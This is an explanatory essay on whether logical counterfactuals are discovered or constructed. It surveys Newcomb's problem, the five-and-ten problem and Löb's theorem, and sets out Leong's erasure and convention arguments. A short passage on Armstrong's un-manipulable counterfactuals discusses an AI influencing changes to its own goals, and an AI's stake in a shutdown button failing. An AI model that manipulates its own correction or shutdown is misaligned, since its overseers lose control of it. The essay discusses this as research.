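# Are logical counterfactuals discovered or constructed? Deflationary and conventionalist views among rationalist writers

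## What is a logical counterfactual, and what would it mean to say that it is constructed?

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. For example, if a short program with no randomness and no input outputs "left", a logical counterfactual might describe what would have happened if it had output "right". Such claims matter in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, because an agent may itself be such a program. To compare its options, it has to consider outputs it will never give.

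The question may have an answer that a good enough theorist could discover, like the sum of two large numbers, or it may have no answer until somebody decides how to build the imagined alternative. The idea of building the alternative recurs throughout the work of Chris Leong, who writes on LessWrong, the rationalist community's web forum. The forum's index page *Counterfactuals* lists more than fifteen posts by Leong from August 2018 to December 2022.

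Even ordinary counterfactuals leave some room for choice. Suppose someone says that an unstruck match would have lit if it had been struck. They are assuming that there was oxygen and that the match was dry. They can't hold every actual fact fixed, because one of those facts is that the match stayed unlit. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman looked for a rule for deciding which facts to keep. The obvious rule, to keep whatever would still have been true if the match had been struck, already relies on counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), most theorists now use context to help decide. For example, the claim that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in charge during the Korean War can sound right in a conversation about his brutality, while the claim that he would have used catapults can sound right in one about his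 weapons.

In *Can Counterfactuals Be True?*, a post of 24 July 2008 now in LessWrong's archive, Eliezer Yudkowsky used an old example, whether someone else would have shot Kennedy if Lee Harvey Oswald had not. Nobody can inspect the world in which Oswald held his fire. Yudkowsky's answer relied on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had shown how to compute a counterfactual from beliefs about the actual world, roughly by disconnecting one event from its causes and recalculating what comes after it. Given a lawful procedure like this, the result depends only on how the actual world is. In LessWrong's vocabulary, the counterfactual belongs to the map (a model of the world) and not to the territory (the world itself). This leaves open why anyone should prefer this procedure to another, such as one that alters as little as possible *after* the event, on which a second gunman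 kills Kennedy anyway.

Pearl's surgery works on events that could have gone otherwise, such as Oswald's shot, which could have missed. The program's output could not have differed in that way, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equaled anything other than 7336, a comparison from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The code entails that the program outputs "left" and nothing else, so supposing that it outputs "right" leads to the contradiction that it both does and does not output "left".

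In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, a rule called the principle of explosion. For example, if a program outputs "left", then either it outputs "left" or it earns a million dollars. If it also does not output "left", then it must earn a million dollars. The same argument proves that it earns nothing. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and a logical counterfactual about a deterministic program is one of these, at least on the most literal reading.

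### Predictors and four decision theories

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, which raises the question of what actions it "could have taken" and what world goes with each of them. Three thought experiments suggest that the answer makes a large difference to what an agent should do.

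In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will take only the one with the million.

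Parfit's Hitchhiker has the same structure but a more natural story. An agent is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and will leave behind anyone she thinks won't pay. Should the agent pay once they reach the city?

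Causal decision theory evaluates an option by imagining that the act and its effects change while everything else stays the same. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box then has a fixed chance of being full, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever that chance is. So the causal agent takes both, the predictor foresees this, and the agent typically leaves with $1,000. The agent also takes both boxes when both are transparent, and refuses to pay the driver.

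Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken that option. It favors taking only the opaque box, because an agent that learns it did so should expect $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for taking both. But once the agent can see the million, or has reached the city, its choice gives it no further evidence about what it stands to win. So it takes both boxes when they are transparent, and it keeps the $1,000 instead of paying the driver.

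An agent following functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, evaluates an option by imagining that its decision function had that option as its output. Everything that depends on the function's output changes too, including the predictor's forecast, since the predictor in effect has a working model of the same function. An FDT agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and pays the driver.

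Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, evaluates policies, which are rules that assign an action to every possible observation. The agent picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, then carries it out. In Soares and Fallenstein's description, the theory also treats the choice as fixing the output of the agent's algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. An updateless agent therefore pays the driver as well, because a policy of paying gets it out of the desert.

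FDT's good results depend on an operation that nobody has defined. The agent must suppose that a mathematical function gives a different output from its actual one, and work out what else would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's beliefs to a scenario in which the sentence is true. They concede that it is unclear how to define one, so they assume that the agent is given a graph showing which things depend on which logical facts. They say that finding such graphs is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares also grant that a full specification of FDT needs logical counterfactuals with non-trivial answers.

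In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the FDT paper for a journal, objected that the theory requires an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood but offers no method for computing what follows. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime, only to derive an absurdity. If FDT agents reasoned that way, they could infer from the supposition that FDT recommends two boxes that the second box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. Schwarz also asks what stays fixed under such a supposition. If FDT gives one output for problem P and another for problem Q, may an agent who imagines a different output for P keep the output for Q? Without an answer, the theory might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

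Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated part of this difficulty, which they considered technical rather than philosophical. They pointed out that human mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be the case if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either that supposition or its opposite is probably contradictory. But those mathematicians don't know which of the two is contradictory, so the analogy applies to an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output, and much less well to one that has.

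Schwarz suggests that the agent can avoid the impossible supposition by imagining being the kind of agent who chooses differently, which is possible. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function I actually run, or whichever function I would be running in the imagined case. A different output is impossible only on the first reading. That reading matters only to an agent who is certain which function it runs and holds that certainty fixed while imagining other outputs. Hardly any human is in that position, though a program with access to its own source code might be.

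### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can read its own code faces this problem even when no predictor is involved. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows this with a choice that should be trivial, in which an agent that cares only about money must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill.

Their agent, A, knows its own code and the code of its universe, U. U pays $10 if A outputs 10 and $5 if A outputs 5. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5 then U pays x, and if A outputs 10 then U pays y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

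The result depends on the word "if", which the agent interprets as material implication, the standard conditional of logic, on which "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false or Y is true. When LessWrong reposted *Can Counterfactuals Be True?*, one reader concluded from this definition that all counterfactuals must be true, since their "if" parts are false. Another replied that counterfactuals can't be material conditionals, because some counterfactuals seem false. The agent uses the material conditional anyway. Let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U pays 5, and if A outputs 10 then U pays 0".

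1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time the agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and outputs 5.
2. In that case U pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because A does not output 10, and a material conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever follows the "then".
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out the reasoning of steps 1 and 2, and hence can prove this conditional.
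4. Löb's theorem, a result of mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation. If a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then the system can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that": □(□P → P) → □P.
5. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent never proves anything false. Since it does not output 10, "if A outputs 10 then U pays 0" and "if A outputs 10 then U pays 10" are both true as material implications, although only the second is sensible. Demski and Garrabrant call the first a spurious counterfactual, because the agent can prove that taking the $10 would be bad only because it does not take the $10. Explosion alone would not produce this result. A commenter in the discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out that the Löb step is peculiar because the agent acts on the proof and thereby makes its conclusion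 true.

Spurious proofs can also mislead agents written differently from this one, which takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. A more even-handed agent could search short proofs first, accept any that settles the payoffs of both actions, and pick the better action. It takes the $10 here, but in an equivalent universe whose code is harder to follow, the spurious proof is shorter than the genuine one, so the agent finds it first.

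Making the agent uncertain about what it will do does not help much either. An agent certain of its action cannot compute probabilities conditional on any other action, because the formula divides zero by zero. Some uncertainty removes this problem, but it does not make the resulting expectations sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent concludes that going right would mean it had gone insane, with all the consequences of that, so it goes left. If this is its only reason for going left, its reasoning is faulty.

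One could instead force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot foresee, and to learn from the results. This works better, but it still misleads an agent whose reliability other people are judging. For example, a would-be security guard might get away with one unpredictable theft, and would learn little from it about the consequences of being a person who steals.

### Three claims about construction

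Someone who calls logical counterfactuals constructed may mean only that they belong to the map: an agent makes them in order to think, and there is no second world for them to describe. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view of the scenarios that an FDT agent compares, which they call "decision-theoretic instruments constructed from beliefs" and liken to notes on scratch paper. They also regard the structure of logical dependence as a large open problem, which the claim about the map does not solve. Demski and Garrabrant argue that calling counterfactuals subjective, or inventions of the agent, does not dissolve the mystery, because intelligent agents do *something* to reach decisions in the real world and nobody has written down what it is.

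A bolder claim is that several constructions are equally permissible. This does not follow from placing counterfactuals in the map, since maps can be wrong. Yudkowsky put them there in his 2008 post and still got a single answer, by fixing the procedure. The LessWrong user DragonGod, in *Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* (2022), proposed one criterion that every valid logical counterfactual must meet. Kocurek's position is somewhere in between. On the account he favours, supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words used to state it, and many reinterpretations are available. He adds that "not anything goes", and that which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on context.

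Accepting many ways of constructing counterfactuals does not establish the boldest claim, that no problem remains. An agent can also construct "If I take the $10, I get nothing" by impeccable logic, and acting on it costs the agent five dollars. Someone who thinks counterfactuals should be judged by the purposes they serve can reply that this one is useless for deliberation. That is a good reply, but a programmer who wants the agent to take the $10 still needs to know which constructions *are* useful for deliberation.

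On a conventionalist view, a counterfactual is right or wrong only relative to rules of construction that people choose for a purpose. On a deflationary view, logical counterfactuals need no special facts, so the problem is smaller than it looks or people have misdescribed it. A writer can hold either view without the other, and without using its name. Jessica Taylor, for example, rejects logical counterfactuals because an agent has only uncertainty about its own action. Her view is deflationary but involves no choice among conventions.

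## How can a choice that the agent never makes be described without contradiction?

Most people on LessWrong agree that the hitchhiker in Parfit's Hitchhiker should pay, but it is surprisingly hard to say why if the driver is a perfect predictor, one who is never wrong about the agent's choice. Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (August 2018) explains the difficulty. A perfect driver never takes a non-payer to town, so the question "What would the non-payer do in town?" is about an impossible situation, and by the principle of explosion every answer follows. Yet the driver's forecast is supposed to be an answer to that question. Leong pointed out in the comments on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, another post from the same month, that if there is no answer, nobody can rule out that the non-payer gets a ride and keeps the money.

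One way to avoid the contradiction is to let the driver make mistakes. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a ride if it is 1, and predicts perfectly otherwise. Even if she drew 120, we can easily imagine that she drew 1, and then a non-payer really would be in town with a choice to make. But an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one that errs 0.01% of the time. For example, an agent that refuses to pay whenever it has any chance of a free ride would not pay the fallible driver, but might still pay the perfect one.

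Another repair is to say that the driver predicts whether the agent could coherently be in town at all. Leong couldn't see what this would mean concretely, or how an agent could commit to not paying in an impossible situation. Everything is true in a contradictory situation, so all such situations look the same, and the agent has nothing in particular to commit to.

### Impossible situations, possible inputs

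Leong solves this by asking about the information the agent receives instead of the situation it is in. A non-payer can't be in town, but it can receive the input "you are in town", just as a programmer can run a program on an input that the program would never receive in actual use.

In Leong's version, the ride costs 50 instead of $1,000, and being left in the desert is a loss of 1,000,000. The version has three "world models with holes", which describe everything except how the hitchhiker decides.

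| Label | World model | What the hitchhiker observes | Driver's prediction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, in the desert | the rules, then desert | depends on the hitchhiker | 0 |
| 2 | End, in town | the rules, then desert, then town | will pay | −50 after paying |
| 3 | End, in the desert | the rules, then desert, then desert | won't pay | −1,000,000 |

The rules of the problem count as observations, as if an oracle had told them to the hitchhiker. The rest goes in steps:

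1. A "fact-derivation algorithm", f, takes a sequence of observations and returns the label of a world model. If o₂ is the sequence that ends in town, then f(o₂) = 2. It returns a label and not the world model itself because, for some agents, no coherent world model goes with those observations.
2. A decision algorithm takes a label and returns an action. Given label 2, "always pay" returns "pay" and "never pay" returns "don't pay".
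3. The driver's prediction is, by definition, whatever the hitchhiker's decision algorithm returns for f(o₂).

So the driver takes the always-payer to town, where it pays and ends with −50. She leaves the never-payer in the desert, where it ends with −1,000,000. The never-payer will never receive label 2, but what it would return for that label is still defined. If it somehow did receive label 2, it could conclude that its model of the world was wrong, and it would still have an action to take.

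This answer is discovered rather than constructed, because anyone can run the function "never pay" on label 2 and see that it returns "don't pay." The modeler's choice comes earlier, in deciding which input stands for which situation. Leong notes that this choice could matter when two different sequences of observations lead to the same world model. An agent might respond differently to each sequence, so the modeler has to add observational detail that decision theorists usually leave out.

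Leong later added a note to the post, having reread the description of updateless decision theory and realized that it already does something very similar. An updateless agent's policy covers even observations that this particular agent could never make without contradiction. The note puts the post's main contribution at exploring a part of the theory that people don't normally examine. (It also gives more detail on the difference: the updateless theory maps an input to a probability distribution over ways the computation might unfold, where f maps it to a single model.)

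The construction does not extend much beyond perfect predictors. An agent can receive the input "the 1000th digit of pi is even" without contradiction, but Leong concedes that this gives few hints about how to solve such problems in general. The construction also compares two different programs, each giving the only output it can. It does not cover a never-payer who wonders what would happen if it *did* pay, because that agent is supposing a different output for the same input.

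### What the players know

The Cooperation Game instead concerns when one agent should treat another's choice as depending on its own. Two players each choose A or B. They get 10 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Player 1 will in fact choose A. Player 2 hears either that the two of them will inevitably make the same decision or that Player 1 will definitely choose A.

Player 2 chooses A in either case, so both statements are true. If Player 2 has heard that the decisions match, then when he imagines choosing B, he imagines Player 1 choosing B as well. If he has heard instead that Player 1 will choose A, he imagines Player 1 still choosing A. Apart from what Player 2 has heard, the physical situation is the same. Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals have more to do with an agent's state of knowledge than with the physical state of the universe. Leong later added a variant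 in which each player hears a different statement, so one models the choices as linked and the other doesn't.

The example shows that dependence can vary with knowledge, but it leaves open what an agent should do when two models of the dependence lead to different choices. For both statements to be true, Player 2 has to choose A whichever one they hear. Suppose each player got 20 if both chose B. Then a Player 2 who heard that the decisions would match would choose B, Player 1 would still choose A, and the statement would be false. So the example works only where both models lead to the same choice. It also doesn't rule out that there is a fact about whether the two players run the same algorithm, and that one of them hasn't learned it.

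Leong adds that a player who hears both statements has no decision problem left, because A is the only choice compatible with them. Given exactly what happened, nothing else was possible. One commenter objected that this assumes determinism, which physicists would have to establish by observation. Another replied that one can build computers in the Game of Life, a simple deterministic grid world. Such a computer could hold a compressed description of its whole world, including itself, and a programmer would still have to work out how it should make decisions. The reply seems right, because the problem arises for any deterministic program, whatever the physics of the universe it runs in.

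### Raw counterfactuals and decision counterfactuals

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (January 2019), Leong turned the point about knowledge into a method. It relies on distinguishing two ways of imagining a different choice. A raw counterfactual is consistent throughout, including its past, while a decision counterfactual changes only the choice, not its past.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other (defecting), though both would do better if neither did. Someone who in fact defects can be imagined cooperating in two ways. In the decision counterfactual, they are the kind of person who defects up to the moment of decision, and then they "magically cooperate". In the raw counterfactual, they were a cooperative sort of person all along.

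Causal decision theory uses decision counterfactuals, which Leong regards as an approximation to raw ones that avoids the work of revising the whole past. People rarely have the data for that revision, and it usually would make no difference to the payoffs. It does make a difference in Newcomb's problem, because making the past fit a different choice requires changing what the agent was like earlier, and therefore what the predictor foresaw and put in the box.

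A causal decision theorist needn't accept that decision counterfactuals approximate anything. On that theory, the agent holds the past fixed because they can't affect it, and accepts a slightly inconsistent story to isolate what the act itself does. Leong argues that inconsistent models "could not have been", so anyone who cares about what could have been must eventually return to raw counterfactuals. This argument is persuasive only if what could have been is what a deliberating agent needs to know.

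Functional decision theory does better by this standard, since it changes the predictor's forecast along with the choice. But it still supposes that f, the agent's decision function, returns b for input x when it in fact returns a. Leong would instead look for another function, f′, that really does return b for x, and substitute it wherever something depends on f. This removes the contradiction by imagining a different kind of agent, much as Schwarz had suggested. But countless functions return b for x, from ones that match f on every other input to ones that match it on none, and Leong says only that f′ should have "certain as of yet unstated similarities to f".

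The alternative is to keep the false supposition and block the bad inferences from it. One way to do this is the chicken rule, which says that if an agent proves it will take some action, it must immediately do something else. If its proofs are reliable, the agent therefore never finds such a proof. Leong considers such devices tricks that let an agent behave as if it had forgotten something about itself, and proposes making the forgetting explicit.

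### Erasure

Ordinary Newcomb's problem doesn't require forgetting any information, because an outside observer can consistently describe both an agent who takes one box and gets $1 million and an agent who takes both and gets $1,000. In the transparent version with a perfect predictor, an agent who sees the million must be about to take one box. Only one raw counterfactual is consistent with what the agent sees, so strictly speaking the agent has no decision to make.

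Leong's method, erasure, removes information until several consistent alternatives remain. Here he erases what the agent will choose, and he must also erase the sight of the million because it reveals the choice. This leaves two kinds of agent, those who see the million and take only that box, and those who see an empty box and take both, for $1,000. The one-boxers do better, so Leong endorses one-boxing. His argument needs two further adjustments. First, the question has to be about whoever is there at the end, whatever they see, rather than about an agent looking at a million dollars. Second, the predictor has to know what a two-boxer would do in front of a full box. That situation is also impossible, so Leong reuses the impossible input from 2018.

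If the observer erases too much knowledge about the agent, the options no longer have definite values. Suppose that agents who take one box then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while agents who take both then choose between $0 and $10 million. If the observer forgets everything about how the agent decides, one-boxers end with either $1,001,000 or $1,002,000, and two-boxers with either $1,000 or $10,001,000. Remembering that the agent maximizes utility would settle the later choices, but it would also settle the present one, again leaving nothing to decide.

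Leong avoids the contradiction by evaluating whole policies. A policy covers all three choices the agent might face, so there are eight policies, each with one definite total. Leong can then safely forget that the agent maximizes utility, because the policy already includes what the agent does later. The best policies take both boxes and then the $10 million. A commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* asked how this differs from updateless decision theory, which also evaluates policies. Leong replied that the updateless theory works only if someone specifies which choices are linked. Erasure was meant to supply those links.

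In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows it maximizes utility can take only the $10, so it has no decision to make. If it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise, its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. The agent therefore takes the $10 without having to try taking the $5. The spurious proof can't arise, because it depends on the agent knowing its own code.

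This skips a step, because the formula assumes that taking the $10 pays $10, which the proof-searching agent failed to work out. A person outside the problem can read the payoffs in its description, but the agent has to find them in the code of a universe that includes the agent's own code. In a universe whose code is harder to follow, knowing what to forget may be as difficult as the original problem.

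A different commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* made a similar point in an exchange with Leong. In the commenter's version of five-and-ten, a decision theorist chooses the agent's code, and the agent has to know that code, reason about it properly and still take the $10. In Leong's version, the agent has already acted and an outside observer wants to know whether it acted well. Leong accepted this description and said that the observer's problem was easier to understand first. The commenter worried that conclusions reached from outside would have to be discarded later, because a real decision theorist is also part of the world. The impossible input has the same difficulty, because an agent may come to know its own action by reasoning about itself, as in five-and-ten, and then the contradiction can't be attributed to an outside input.

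### What decides which information to erase?

In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (2019), Leong lists three assumptions that can't all hold if the agent two-boxes: the agent sees the million, the million is there only if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the predictor is perfect. At least one must be dropped. Dropping either the first or the third gives a consistent description, but the better choice depends on which we drop. Without the first, a two-boxer gets $1,000 and a one-boxer gets $1 million. If the agent still sees the million but the predictor can be wrong, a two-boxer gets $1,001,000 because the predictor made a mistake, while a one-boxer still gets $1 million.

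Leong's 2019 method has no rule that would exclude the second erasure. He says that one should forget information "that doesn't affect the outcome", but this can't be the whole rule, since he erases what is in the box in his own treatment of the problem. He also limits the method, at least at first, to problems in which the reward depends only on what the agent does or what a predictor expects it to do. This limit excludes a game that pays only agents who pick the alphabetically first option *because* it comes first, but it doesn't help to choose between the two erasures, because the reward depends only on actual and predicted choices in both.

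Leong had argued that a criterion for forgetting would give us logical counterfactuals for free. The commenter who had debated five-and-ten with him also complained that forgetting has "so many free parameters" that it hardly reduces the problem, and said one might as well claim that a logical counterfactual would give us decision theory for free. Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics have many free parameters too, and that nobody should expect more at such an early stage, but he withdrew "for free" as a slight exaggeration. He told the commenter who had asked about updateless decision theory that he hadn't spent much time on how to determine what to forget. Even if people could only decide this by hand, case by case, he thought it would be valuable to learn what assumptions their intuitions relied on.

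He also countered that those who allow inconsistent actions have no criterion for which ones to consider. The commenter was not persuaded, because a robot's programmer usually knows what the robot can do. The difficulty is working out what would follow from the actions it won't take. The commenter has the stronger argument here, because listing the available actions is easy, and erasure was supposed to supply their consequences.

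### The simulation objection

By November 2019 Leong had doubts about the central example, because having to forget that one had seen a full box had "always felt kind of shaky". He now thought that people who discuss the problem loosen this fact rather than erase it. They replace "the agent sees a full box" with "the agent sees a full box, *or* the predictor simulates the agent seeing one", which a two-boxer can satisfy.

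A commenter on the post couldn't see why any of this was necessary, arguing that the predictor can simulate a two-boxer, show the simulation a full box and see what it does. The commenter wrote a small Haskell program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome of the transparent problem, and asked Leong which part of the program was wrong.

Leong didn't think any part of it was wrong. The usual statement of the problem says that *you* see a full box, not that you or a simulation of you sees one. Taken literally, it leaves you only one possible choice. The program replaces the literal problem with a similar one that has two possible choices. Leong agreed with the replacement but wanted people to justify it. A working program can still formalize the wrong problem, just as a valid proof can have a false premise. The commenter was satisfied, and concluded that Leong was "trying to justify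 the approach that people are already using".

Leong also objected to assuming at the outset that every simulation of an agent is that agent. To predict someone's choices, a simulation only has to make the same choices in decision problems. It could even be an agent with opposite goals that reasons badly enough to end up doing the same things. Another participant replied that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation of them, any more than between dogs and things that are nearly dogs, so decision theory can't have separate rules for each. Leong could accept a fuzzy line, since he objected only to the initial assumption.

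The exchange suggests that construction enters when the English description is translated into a program. Once the problem is a program, there is a fact about what a two-boxer would do in front of a full box, and the Haskell code computes it. But no computation can settle whether that program is the right reading of the description, which, taken literally, rules out the two-boxer. Leong's worry would not have arisen if the problem had originally been stated as code, although the agent inside would still have needed a way to reason about its own options.

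Leong concluded that thinking in terms of erasure could be "incredibly misleading", and that one should ask which assumption to erase *or relax*. He kept the name at first, but in March 2021, in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, he described the erasure model as one "that I no longer endorse". He gave no reason there, so his 2019 complaint is the closest thing to an explanation.

Leong continued to defend consistent alternatives with different pasts. In 2021 he argued that a counterfactual has to differ from the actual world somewhere, and that if only the choice and its effects differ, the agent changes character by magic at the last moment. He concluded that whoever builds the alternative should adjust its past as well. The builder works backward from the choice, but causes still come before their effects inside the finished alternative, so the choice doesn't cause the past.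 Leong acknowledged that he had no complete theory of counterfactuals, and that his case for consistency appealed to a vague intuition that a counterfactual should be something that "could have happened".

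## If counterfactuals are constructed, what makes one construction better than another?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who posts on LessWrong, came to this question from a design problem. He had proposed rewarding an AI for what would have happened if things had been different, but that instruction is incomplete until someone specifies the difference. Armstrong's *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* compares four ways to do so. The counterfactuals involved concern ordinary events rather than the outputs of fixed programs.

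### Four ways to disregard a brawl

In Armstrong's example, RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts, says that this conviction is spent, and tells the jury to act as if RM had not been in the brawl. One juror thinks that anyone in that brawl is almost certainly of bad character, and that if RM is of bad character, he is almost certainly guilty. The problem is how this juror should follow the judge's instruction.

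Armstrong's causal construction uses Pearl's surgery. The juror detaches the brawl from its causes and sets it to "false", but still remembers that the journalist mentioned it and that the judge ordered everyone to disregard it. If RM was never in a brawl, the best remaining explanation is a conspiracy to frame him. A guilty man wouldn't need to be framed, so the juror acquits, which is clearly not what the judge meant.

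Pearl's full procedure for counterfactuals avoids the conspiracy because it recalculates whatever comes after the change, and if the brawl hadn't happened, nobody in court would have mentioned it. But the procedure also uses the actual evidence to infer what was true before the change. If RM brawled because of his bad character, the juror learns from the brawl that RM is a thug, imagines that he was still a thug but missed this fight, and convicts him anyway.

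The result also depends on which way the causal arrows point. Suppose the jury has seen a tattoo marking RM as a member of the Montague gang, and knows that every Montague was in the brawl. If membership led to the brawl, the surgery leaves the juror believing that RM is a Montague, that every Montague was there, and that RM wasn't. If the brawl was instead an initiation ceremony that led to membership, the same surgery cuts different links. Armstrong considers this a general weakness, because most laws of physics work in both directions of time and a modeler can often draw an arrow either way.

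On the evidential construction, the juror treats "RM was not in the brawl" as new evidence and cuts nothing. The conspiracy remains, and the juror must now explain the tattoo as well. Perhaps a mad tattooist marks people in their sleep. If such strange things happen, RM may be innocent too.

Both constructions go wrong because the juror keeps every observation. In the closest-world construction, the juror can drop some of them, changing the world only as much as necessary to be able to reason about it. The juror imagines a trial with no outburst from the journalist and no tattoo. They know this isn't the actual trial, but it is easy to imagine and has no conspirators. This construction requires a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for later.

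This works less well if the juror is an old friend of RM who watched him plan the brawl, saw it happen and discussed the videos with him afterwards. The closest world would then have to omit a large part of the juror's own life. For such cases Armstrong suggests using the closest model, in which the juror reasons as a generic juror would about a generic defendant and disregards the brawl from that position. Similarly, most people can easily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist, who knows that it was about 66 million, would have to set aside a career's worth of evidence.

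Which simpler model to use depends on why someone is asking. If a television commentator gave the figure of 55 million, the point may be to imagine that the commentator is well informed, in which case the fossils don't matter. If the point is to imagine palaeontologists hiding the true date, an expert should set aside what they know about their colleagues and consider the plot as an outsider would. In the trial, the purpose is a fair verdict, so the juror should ignore what the brawl suggests about RM's character and not speculate about the judge.

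So the purpose can rule out a well-defined construction, but it is less clear that it can supply one. A commenter complained that most of the difficulty lies in the last step, where a program would have to find the common-sense model the speaker had in mind. Human readers recognize the conspiracy as a mistake because they already know what a fair trial requires. Another commenter suggested giving the verdict to a subagent that receives only a list of permitted observations. This is close to Leong's erasure and suits a judge who wants to keep one fact out of a verdict, but it would not tell an agent what follows from an action it won't take.

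An earlier proposal of Armstrong's shows how a construction can suit one purpose and not another. In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), he wanted counterfactuals that an AI could not influence for its own benefit. The designer picks a random event X that the AI can't affect, and arranges that the AI's goals change only if X = 1, which is almost certain. "What if the goals had not changed?" then means "What if X = 0?" Nate Soares objected that an agent using this method for its own choices could end up following causal decision theory and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Armstrong replied that he hadn't meant it for the agent's own decisions. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised a problem that affects even the intended use. If a button almost never fails, an AI that plans for the case where the button fails will care a great deal about how people behave in that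 bizarre case, and they may well panic and turn the AI off.

In a comment on *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Leong drew a more general conclusion than Armstrong had. He wrote that counterfactuals are something we construct rather than an intrinsic part of the world, and that once we know what we are constructing them for, "we'll be 90% of the way towards constructing them".

### Conventions and good decisions

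Leong had been looking for that purpose since September 2019, when he first raised the question in *Counterfactuals are an Answer, Not a Question*. That November, in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, he looked at how the wording of a decision problem indicates what to keep fixed. In Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is usually called Omega, "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega would be right whatever you chose, while "You find out from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly" may mean only that Omega is right about the choice you actually make.

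The same goes for the boxes. "The first box always contains $1000" applies in the alternatives, while "the first box contains $1000" may not. If a problem says that a box contains either nothing or $1 million, and that *in this case* it contains $1 million, readers will take the first statement as a rule and the second as a fact about this occasion, because the first would otherwise be pointless. Statements introduced as rules of the game also tend to hold in every alternative, since people normally try to win within them.

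Leong saw that this could make erasure unnecessary. If the problem's wording already shows which statements hold in every alternative, nobody has to work out what to forget. If it doesn't, the problem is ambiguous.

Leong also saw that this view sounds wrong, because counterfactuals determine which decisions are good, and good decisions don't seem to be a matter of social convention. He promised an answer in a later post and, as a hint, linked to a comment by Abram Demski about probabilities being somewhere between subjective and objective. When a reader objected that there is only one world and no "what could have been", Leong largely agreed, but thought that people could still construct a "meaningful (but non-unique)" notion of counterfactuals in the map.

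Separating the description of a problem from the agent's situation removes part of the worry. Convention can settle which game an author is describing, just as it settles whether "chess" includes castling, and that game may still have a best move. But a real agent has no author's wording to consult. If it faces an actual predictor, it has to decide for itself whether to imagine the forecast changing along with its choice, and it will lose money if it decides badly.

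### The circularity argument

In June 2021 Leong replaced his abstract question with a more concrete one, asking why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals. For example, why didn't he expect the world to explode if he published his post? His answer led him back to his starting point.

1. People don't construct counterfactuals to be pretty or funny. They construct them to be useful, and a construction is better if it is more useful.
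2. For an agent making decisions, a construction is useful if agents who use it tend to do better than agents who use a different one.
3. "Tend to do better" compares how agents would fare across a range of possible worlds.
4. The result depends on which worlds are in the range. Somebody could include only a world like ours and a world with unicorns and fountains of gold.
5. The reason not to use that range is that an agent who based its decisions on it would do badly. But this is another claim about how agents would fare across a range of possible worlds.
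6. So an agent that starts with a set of worlds W will conclude that agents who rely on W decide well, and that agents who rely on other sets decide worse, except where the difference doesn't matter. The test returns what the agent already believed.

Leong later pointed out that the test uses counterfactuals twice, because we have to imagine adopting frameworks we don't have, then imagine using them in circumstances we may never meet. He concluded that people can understand counterfactuals only from inside the practice of using them.

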